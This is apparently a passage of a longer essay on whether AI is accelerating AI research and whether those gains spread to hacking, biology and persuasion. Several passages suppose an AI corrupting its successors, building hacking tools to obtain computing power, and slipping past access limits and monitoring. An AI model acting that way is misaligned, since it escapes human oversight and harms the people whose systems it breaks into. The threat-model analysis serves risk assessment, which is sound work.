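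Code is one product of research. In its October 2026 securities filing, Anthropic reported that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September, and that each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. But AI tends to write longer programs for the same job, and researchers who can get code easily ask for things they wouldn't have bothered to write. Suppose coding and all other research work matter equally, so that research output rises with the square root of code output. Then 45 times as much code would mean 6.7 times as much research if every line is as useful as before, but only three times as much if a fifth of the lines are that useful and the rest add nothing.

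Anthropic has also tested research judgement, which is harder to measure than code output. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an experiment that compared Claude's choice of what to do next with the human researcher's at difficult moments in real research sessions. Claude's choice held up 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026.

### Trials with and without AI

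The most direct way to measure output is to let people use AI on some randomly chosen tasks and forbid it on the rest. METR did this in early 2025 with 16 experienced programmers working on 246 real tasks in their own open-source projects. The programmers expected AI to make them 24% faster, but it made them 19% slower. Afterwards, they still believed it had made them 20% faster. The AI systems of early 2025 are long out of date, so the slowdown is weak evidence about current ones. But companies often ask their staff how much AI helps, and the programmers' mistake shows that such estimates can be wrong.

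METR was already running a longer replication when its *November 2025 progress report* (2025) came out. In February 2026, METR estimated that AI cut the time per task by 18% for programmers from the first trial and by 4% for new recruits, though both estimates were compatible with no effect. It thought the true gain was probably larger, because many programmers had held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. Such trials can measure less as AI becomes more useful, because it gets harder to find people willing to work without it.

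Surveys avoid that problem, but respondents can make the same mistake as the programmers. In its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) found that a staff survey on the use of AI provided little evidence about risk, partly because the sample was small and people are known to answer such questions badly.

### The pace at Anthropic

The best evidence on overall progress comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. They concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a speedup near 1.3 or 3 times.

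The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gives 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'.

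Scores on Epoch AI's public index are closer to the lower figure. They rose by about 14 points a year from o1-mini (September 2024) to GPT-5 (August 2025), and by about 19 points a year, a third faster, from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5.2 (November 2026). This is only a crude check because it uses three models from two companies.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration at Anthropic. It tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, although other causes probably mattered more in late 2025, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including its reasons for the 80% estimate. Outsiders can therefore partly check that progress sped up, but they have to trust METR's judgment about the cause, which matters most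 for a feedback loop.

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) estimates how much AI must be helping researchers if it has doubled the overall pace of progress. Capability grows through both more chips and better software. If software used to supply half of the progress, and chips keep growing at the old rate, software must improve three times as fast to double the total. If it used to supply two thirds, it must improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra widens this to between two and three times, because the size of the acceleration and how much of it AI caused are both uncertain. Cotra assumes that research labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, so the speed-up in labour must be the square of the speed-up in software, or between four and nine times. After months of fast progress the easiest discoveries are gone, which raises the figure to perhaps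 ten.

Anthropic's staff informally estimate that AI speeds up their work about twelve times, which Cotra finds surprisingly close to the calculated range of four to nine. This is weak support for the calculation, because the staff may be as wrong about their speed-up as the programmers METR studied. The calculation is also sensitive to its assumptions. If labour counted for two thirds of software research instead of half, the range would fall to 2.8 to 5.2.

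METR's finding bears on the dispute about compute. On Whitfill and Wu's lower estimate, extra researchers achieve almost nothing without extra experiments. If AI labour has nearly doubled the pace of research at Anthropic, that estimate is probably too pessimistic, unless AI helped mainly by making experiments cheaper to run.

### Whether the pace keeps rising

A figure of 1.9 compares one period with another, so it shows that the pace has risen once. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, a series of forum posts, replotted METR's graph and found that the data also fit a history in which scores jump when Anthropic introduces Mythos, a larger family of models, and then rise 1.63 times as fast as before. A jump that comes from building a larger model doesn't require feedback, so on this reading AI's contribution to research needs to account for less of the acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026),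 in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, replies that a single jump was a defensible reading of the public models, but not once Anthropic's unreleased models are included. That rules out a jump alone, though a jump followed by a smaller acceleration is still possible.

*METR Time Horizons* reports that the Epoch Capabilities Index had already begun to rise about twice as fast in early 2024, when AI agents did hardly any AI research. One doubling in pace is therefore not a sign of self-amplification unless we know what caused it. Spacing the index's points differently could also make the recent acceleration look like steady growth.

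Cotra has a good reason to infer more from the figures. As discoveries get harder, AI must help increasingly just to maintain the faster pace, because the human workforce is growing no faster than it used to. A year at double the old pace would then mean that AI's contribution has been growing. But it might be growing only fast enough to offset the difficulty, in which case progress would be exponential at a faster rate, without an explosion. Cotra warns that superintelligence could be less than a year away, but explicitly only if the acceleration compounds.

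In one of Anthropic's tests, a model has to speed up the training code of a small language model. In *Automating AI Research*, Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gives average speed-ups of 2.9 times in May 2025, 16.5 in November, 30 in February 2026 and 52 in April. A person would need four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speed-up. The average speed-up doubled about every 2.4 months in the first interval, 3.5 in the second and 2.5 in the third, so growth was very fast but didn't clearly accelerate.

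The experiment proposed earlier, in which different models get the same chips and try to make training cheaper, would test self-amplification more directly. Widening gaps between successive generations of models would be evidence of growing returns. Such comparisons may soon get harder. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming more difficult to measure.

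### Whether particular gains reached the next model

In 2025 Google DeepMind described AlphaEvolve, a system that uses the company's language model, Gemini, to propose changes to a program and an automatic test to select which versions to keep. AlphaEvolve found a better way to divide up the matrix multiplications in a kernel (low-level code that runs an operation on a chip) used to train Gemini. This made the kernel 23% faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1%. Google used the new kernel, so an AI system helped produce its own successors. But halving the training time would take 69 successive cuts of 1%.

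Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, reported a larger gain on a much smaller model in March 2026. He left an AI agent running for two days to adjust the training code of nanochat, a small language model. It tried about 700 changes and found about 20 that helped. These also worked on a larger version of nanochat, and together they cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, from 2.02 hours to 1.80. The next nanochat will therefore train faster, but nanochat can't do AI research, and the model behind the agent did not change. For the agent's work to improve the model behind it, the same changes would have to improve the training of a frontier model, whose developers may already have found them.

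OpenAI's work on matrix multiplication doesn't by itself make any training run cheaper, even though neural networks spend most of their arithmetic multiplying matrices. In October 2026 the company published an AI-generated method that multiplies two very large n-by-n matrices in about n^2.25 operations, compared with n^3 for the schoolbook method. For matrices with 10,000 rows, that is a thousand times fewer operations if both methods have the same constant factor. But fast methods have usually had enormous constants, and a constant more than a thousand times the schoolbook method's would make the new method slower at that size. In November OpenAI also proved a matching lower bound, as Andreas Maier reports in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026). No method can therefore have a lower exponent, so AI can't repeat this particular improvement.

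A result from a small experiment can also fail to hold in a real product. Clark describes a team of AI agents at Anthropic that worked on the AI safety problem of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors. The agents' techniques beat the method Anthropic's researchers had designed but did not carry over to a production model.

### From mathematics to AI research

In August and September 2025, 25 leading AI researchers from companies and universities were interviewed about whether AI would automate their field. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. They agreed that recursive improvement was possible and that AI would move from assisting researchers to developing AI by itself, but disagreed about when this would happen and what would follow. University researchers were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers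 at the leading companies, who see more of the evidence but also have more reason to believe in their employers' plans. The interviews took place before the acceleration that METR dates from October 2025.

Patel's change of mind in November 2026 came largely from AI's progress in mathematics. In about three years, AI went from adding four-digit numbers unreliably to solving one of the Millennium Prize problems, among the most famous in the subject, in 88 hours. Ord objects that AI systems have shown very little ability to ask powerful questions or open new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that they solved the problem without that ability, and that AI research needs it less than mathematics does. Mathematicians want to understand their subject, and settling many conjectures contributes only a little to that, whereas AI companies mainly want training methods that work, whether or not anyone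 understands why. A system with persistence and wide knowledge could therefore achieve a great deal by combining ideas from neighbouring fields. Clark similarly thinks that AI has advanced mostly through unglamorous engineering, with only an occasional new idea.

Patel's example is the transformer. Attention, its main ingredient, was in use before 2017, and Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, thinks someone could have invented the transformer two years earlier. That is easy to believe in hindsight, but in 2015 researchers could have combined the available ideas in countless ways, and they had no sign that this combination was the one to try at large scale.

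Patel's argument is weakest where it moves from checking proofs to checking training methods. A computer can check a formal proof with little computation, and a correct proof stays correct. But a training method that beats the alternatives on a small model may do worse than them on a large one, and finding out can take months and many chips. Karpathy's agent could try 700 changes in two days because nanochat is small. The comparison with mathematics is good at that scale, and AI companies can gain a lot from such searches, but the comparison is less convincing for the few expensive decisions about what to build next. Patel also concedes, in his replies to objections, that current models lack basic learning abilities and are less productive as a result.

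## Whether gains in AI research spread to dangerous capabilities

A system that was skilled only at AI research could keep Good's loop running without being able to hack a bank, design a virus or win an argument. An explosion in AI research ability therefore leaves open which other abilities would rise with it, and how fast.

If intelligence is a single variable, every ability rises together, so gains in AI research spread to dangerous capabilities. Proponents of the narrower versions of the argument can't assume this. They may show that the loop accelerates, but warnings of catastrophe concern what AI systems could do to people, and cheaper training of neural networks doesn't hurt anyone by itself. They still have to show that dangerous capabilities rise with AI research ability or, in Chalmers's terms, that H rises with G.

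How fast a dangerous capability such as hacking improves depends on how much of the progress in AI software carries over to it. Forethought estimates that the software behind language models has recently doubled in efficiency about every six months. Suppose automation raises this to ten doublings in a year. If all ten help with hacking as much as past doublings did, AI's hacking ability makes five years' progress in one year. If only one does, hacking ability improves half as fast as it does now, even though software efficiency is growing five times as fast.

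Ord points out that a single AI with bad goals could corrupt every later system it helps to build. Faster progress would also widen a leading company's advantage over a rival a few months behind, making a winner-takes-all outcome more likely. Both dangers seem to need very little spread of gains beyond AI research. But a corrupted successor or a large lead is dangerous mainly because of what the later systems can do, so both still depend on whether the gains spread to dangerous capabilities.

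Gains in AI research could reach another ability in four main ways:

1. Better training methods improve models at everything they learn.
2. Skills overlap, as programming and hacking do.
3. A system that excels at AI research builds another system for a chosen skill.
4. A general-purpose agent learns the new field by itself.

Better training and overlapping skills can produce a dangerous ability that nobody wanted, but a system is built for a particular skill only if a person or an AI chooses that skill.

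### Better training when no program can check the answers

OpenAI's GPT-3 was essentially a larger version of GPT-2, but it could write working programs, translate and compose poems, while GPT-2 produced mostly incoherent text. Forethought gives this as an example of new abilities that come from more computing power alone. More efficient training can have the same effect without more chips.

But a company can instead use the gain to lower its prices, as OpenAI mostly did when it moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-3.5 Turbo. Some gains also mainly help one field. Forethought cites an analysis of improvements that developers add after the main training, such as better prompts and tools. In a particular field, a single improvement often helped as much as multiplying the computing power by more than five, and occasionally by about a hundred. Other fields may not benefit as much, or at all.

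Ord's doubt about automatic checks applies here too. A program can check a sum or run a piece of code, but it can't check whether a negotiating strategy is wise. So performance on such questions may level off no matter how efficient AI becomes.

Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, trained copies of a small language model on 5,000 prompts each and changed only the type of prompt and the source of the reward. One copy trained on competition mathematics, and a program checked its answers. Another trained on ordinary conversation, and its replies were scored by a reward model, a second neural network trained on human preferences. The table also includes General-Reasoner, a model of the same size trained on 46 times as many questions, which came from many subjects and had checkable answers. All scores are percentages.

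| Training | Mathematics (MATH500) | Programming (HumanEval) | Conversation (AlpacaEval 2) | Conversation (Arena-Hard) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics, checked by a program | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| General-Reasoner | 77.0 | 85.4 | 30.3 | 65.0 |
| Conversation, scored by a reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

Practice on mathematics problems greatly improved programming, although the problems included almost no programming. It also improved conversation, but only up to the plateau that Ord describes, and practice on General-Reasoner's much larger set of checkable questions didn't get past that plateau.

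The last row is a partial reply to Ord. The reward model had no access to correct answers, yet training with it improved mathematics performance nearly as much as mathematics practice did and produced an AlpacaEval score about twice as high. So a field without automatic checks can still supply a useful training signal.

The reward model had learned which replies people prefer, and another language model judged both conversation tests. Knowing what people like is a large part of a skill like persuasion, but people's preference for one military plan or proposed pathogen over another is poor evidence that it would work.

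### What carries over from mathematics

The training experiments described earlier also tested overlap between skills, and found that practice in one subject sometimes helped another and sometimes hurt it. Two further studies show how much the result can depend on the details.

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested over 20 publicly available reasoning models and found that most that did well in mathematics had not gained much elsewhere. They then trained one model, Qwen3-14B-Base, on mathematics alone. Reinforcement learning raised its score from 42.6% to 57.7% on PhD-level science questions and from 29.7% to 40.6% on programming, but only from 37.6% to 40.2% on medical exam questions.

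To measure how far gains in mathematics spread, Huan and colleagues divide the average percentage gain on other reasoning tests by the average percentage gain in mathematics. The result is 79.6%, but most of that comes from one planning test, on which the score rose from 10.7% to 65.4%. Without that test, the figure is about 15%.

The starting score of 10.7% is also suspicious, because the same base model scored 54.3% on that planning test in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026). Perhaps the model could already plan fairly well in the first study but didn't give its answers in the format the scoring program expected.

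Cheng and colleagues trained this model and one of Google's Gemma models on 48,000 mathematics problems from Huan and colleagues. The table shows percentage scores before and after reinforcement learning.

| Test | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 14.3 → 33.1 | 25.9 → 28.4 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.4 → 35.3 | 30.5 → 30.8 |
| PhD-level science (GPQA-Diamond) | 42.4 → 47.3 | 38.1 → 35.9 |
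| Medical exams (HEAD-QA) | 36.1 → 37.0 | 39.2 → 38.7 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 54.3 → 66.1 | 69.3 → 65.0 |
| Using software tools (ToolUse) | 30.9 → 22.7 | 43.3 → 52.6 |

After the same practice, one model's score rose and the other's fell on each of four of the six tests. Gemma also improved much less at mathematics, so it had a smaller gain to spread to other skills. Both models became worse at refusing harmful requests, which matters for safety even when no dangerous skill has improved.

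Training by imitation hurt the model's other skills more. When Qwen learned from a larger model's worked solutions, its score in competition mathematics rose to 63.0%, nearly twice what reinforcement learning achieved. But its programming score fell from 29.4% to 18.8%, and its tool-use score fell from 30.9% to 4.1%. AI companies can presumably limit such losses by training on a mix of subjects, but the result shows that a large gain in one kind of reasoning need not raise the others.

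Cheng and colleagues attribute the unevenness to the strategies a model uses. Training makes some strategies more frequent and others rarer, so it helps with a new task if the favoured strategies work there and hurts if the task needs one of the others. They compared 16 answers to each of 240 questions before and after mathematics training. The average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. Even so, 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy absent from the original model's 16 answers to the same question.

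An AI company that discovers a better training method can apply it to every subject for which it has data, whereas a model that practises mathematics improves at other subjects mainly through overlapping skills. Weak transfer between subjects is therefore evidence that gains won't spread very far through overlapping skills, but it isn't evidence that better training methods can't cause broad improvement.

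### Hacking without hacking data

In July 2026, hacking skill seemed able to lag well behind general ability. Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored close to leading American models on popular benchmarks but far behind them on hacking and mathematics, according to The Decoder. Government evaluators gave it 41 tasks exploiting flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. TechInformed reports that Kimi K3 never ran code of its own choosing, while the strongest comparison models did so on an average of 20 tasks. NIST, the US standards institute, cautions that its overall estimate of Kimi K3's hacking ability comes from this one benchmark.

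Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, came out in October. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes it as the same base model with much more reinforcement learning, across hundreds of fields. During this training, Moonshot noticed the model getting steadily better at exploiting software flaws. Moonshot traced the improvement to security material in the general training data and to security tasks among the practice problems. It then removed both, kept the ordinary programming tasks, and measured the difference.

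On Moonshot's test, the model receives a program's source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and has three attempts to make the program run code of the attacker's choice. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, security material kept | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released, security material removed | 81% |

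The new training added about 57 points, and nearly 48 of them remained after the removal. The removal looks more effective when measured by the failure rate, which it doubled from 9.5% to 19%, but most of the improvement still did not depend on the material that Moonshot took out.

This makes sense because exploiting a flaw is ordinary programming done for a different purpose. The attacker has to read unfamiliar code, work out what it does with unexpected input, write a program that triggers the flaw, and debug that program until it works.

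Programming may not explain all of the 81%. Moonshot's filter probably missed some security material, and the original Kimi K3 had presumably been trained on plenty of text about hacking before the extra training. The comparison is still the best evidence here of a dangerous skill rising with a useful one, because Moonshot tried to separate the two and mostly failed. AI research involves a lot of programming, so hacking is probably the dangerous skill that would rise fastest in an intelligence explosion.

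### Building a system for a chosen skill

Biology overlaps less with AI research. In Cheng and colleagues' experiment, training on mathematics raised or lowered medical exam scores by less than one point. A model can't work out by reasoning which drug causes which side effect if it has never encountered that information.

General training on text does supply many such facts. In *Virology Capabilities Test* (2025), Jasper Götting, Pedro Medeiros and colleagues set questions about practical problems in virus laboratories. Expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities, even with internet access, while OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%. However, answering questions about laboratory work is easier than doing it, and a mistake in the laboratory can waste weeks on failed cultures.

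An AI that is excellent at AI research could contribute to biology without knowing the subject. It could build a specialized model, as Google DeepMind's researchers did with AlphaFold. Of the four routes, this one could reach the most capabilities, because it needs no overlap between AI research and the target skill. But AlphaFold learned from protein structures that biologists had spent decades measuring. No comparable dataset exists for most of what a weapons designer would want to know, and a better learning algorithm can't extract facts that nobody has recorded.

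Someone would then have to do experiments, and these don't speed up just because the AI does. Karpathy's agent tried 700 changes to a training program in two days, but a cell culture takes time to grow. A system with better judgement would need fewer experiments, and robots could run many at once, so the experiments would delay progress rather than block it permanently. But an explosion in AI research could still be over before the first round of biological experiments is finished.

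Persuasion has different obstacles. People supply the data by talking, and a company can measure whether they change their minds. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg, Ben Tappin and colleagues had 19 language models discuss 707 political issues with nearly 77,000 people. Special training increased the models' persuasiveness by up to 51% and better prompts by up to 27%, and both mattered more than the models' size. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

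In that experiment, persuasiveness came mainly from deliberate effort and less from general scale. This is mildly reassuring about accidental spillover, but less so if AI makes training cheap, because a political campaign or a government could then afford to make that effort.

A skill that someone has to choose to build may never appear if nobody does. Moonshot's decision to remove security material shows that a company can choose restraint, but one company's restraint has limited effect. By Moonshot's own count, a rival open model from DeepSeek scored 85.7% on the same hacking test, higher than the filtered Kimi, so anyone who wanted the stronger hacking model could use DeepSeek's. As automated research lowers the cost of building a specialized model, more people can choose to build one, and the skill will appear if any of them does.

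An AI might also make the choice. A system doing AI research might build a hacking tool because it helps with some other task, such as getting more computing power. It could do this without already being good at hacking, as long as it recognised that hacking would be useful and had a way to test the tool.

### Agents that learn the field themselves

A general-purpose agent could study the new field itself, without the specialist, by reading about it, practising and keeping notes. It would then need AI research to give it persistence, planning and the ability to notice and correct mistakes, rather than knowledge of the field.

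*Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* (2026), by the security company Irregular, suggests that these general skills matter a great deal. The company concluded that Kimi K3 trailed the best models more in reliability over long operations than in knowledge of security. The best models were better at adapting after setbacks and at turning partial progress into a working attack.

Reliability has a sharp effect on long tasks. Suppose an attack takes 50 steps, each with the same chance of success, and one failure ends it:

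| Chance of getting each step right | Chance of completing all 50 |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5% |
| 95% | 8% |
| 99% | 61% |
| 99.9% | 95% |

The table exaggerates the difficulty because real agents can often retry a failed step. But it shows how a moderate gain in a general skill, reliability, can turn an attack that almost never works into one that nearly always does. A company that trains agents to carry out long research projects is training that same skill.

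The UK AI Security Institute may have seen this effect. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models compromised the institute's hardest simulated network without human help in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Yet GPT-6 Astra is hardly ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol on the general indices described earlier.

OpenAI may also have given the later models more practice at security, so general reliability may not explain the whole jump. Either way, someone watching only the general scores would have had little warning. This is a problem for governments because most proposals for regulating AI use computing power as the trigger. Forethought points out that in a software intelligence explosion the chips stay the same while the abilities change, so regulators would have to test the systems that companies use internally. The jump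 on the simulated network suggests that they would have to test each dangerous ability separately.

Agents that teach themselves face the same obstacles as everyone else when they can't practise. An agent can learn to attack networks by failing thousands of times in simulation, but it can't practise a coup or a pandemic that way, and a simulation of either would be only as good as existing knowledge of how people and diseases behave. Patel's concession that current models lack basic learning abilities also matters more for these tasks than for AI research, where a model can make up for slow learning with a huge number of easily repeated trials.

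### Capability and power

Suppose an explosion does spread and AI systems become far better than people at hacking, biology and persuasion. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that this would not be enough for a catastrophe. They distinguish capability from power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. People today have much the same brains as people ten thousand years ago but far more power, because they have better technology and institutions. Likewise, a very capable AI may have little power if it lacks money, access or permission to act.

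On this view, people can let capability rise and still stop it from turning into power by giving each system only the access its task requires, monitoring what it does and keeping the means to shut it off. They can also use AI to strengthen their defences.

Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that AI will far exceed human ability in some of the fields people fear most. They predict that AI won't do much better than trained people at forecasting elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They think chance and human stubbornness limit performance in these fields, and that skilled people are already close to the limit. They point out that many experiments on persuasion ask participants only to change an opinion, which they can do without giving anything up. This is a fair objection to using Hackenburg and colleagues' results as evidence that AI could talk a guard into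 opening a gate.

Ord makes a compatible point about the limits of intelligence. Even a perfect reasoner would have to run experiments to learn about the world, would be unable to predict some chaotic systems, and could lose a game to an opponent with a big enough advantage, just as a flawless chess player who starts without a queen can lose to a good player.

The British test measured capability under favourable conditions. The simulated network had no defenders responding to the attack, and the institute had switched off the safeguards that OpenAI applies to public versions of its models. To have the corresponding power, a model would also need a connection to a real target, time to work, and a way to avoid detection.

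Capability is less separate from power in hacking than in most fields, though, because hacking is itself a way to gain access. A system that can break into other computers can acquire computing power, passwords and money without permission. Limits on its access work only if it can't get around them, and the people who set those limits would be relying on software that the system might understand better than they do.

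Defenders can use the same skill. Moonshot argued, in Maier's account, that open models help teams audit old code that security experts rarely look at. This might favour defence over several years, since a flaw that someone fixes is gone for good. But it probably favours attack over several weeks, because an attacker needs only one unrepaired flaw, while defenders have to install every repair on every machine.

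Much therefore depends on how fast AI improves and who has the new systems. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread through society slowly, giving institutions time to adapt and defenders roughly comparable tools. An intelligence explosion inside one company would break that assumption. If the company's systems pulled five years ahead of everyone else's within a year, its rivals and the public would have to defend themselves with tools five years behind. People who expect an explosion and people who expect AI to be a normal technology thus disagree mainly about whether anyone would have time to stop greater capability from turning into power, and less about whether capability and power are the same thing.

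The distinction is also less reassuring about people who use AI than about AI itself. Governments, armies and large criminal groups already have money, access and staff. Some of them lack the skill to break into a well-defended network or make a dangerous virus, and a capable AI system would give them that skill even if it had no power of its own.
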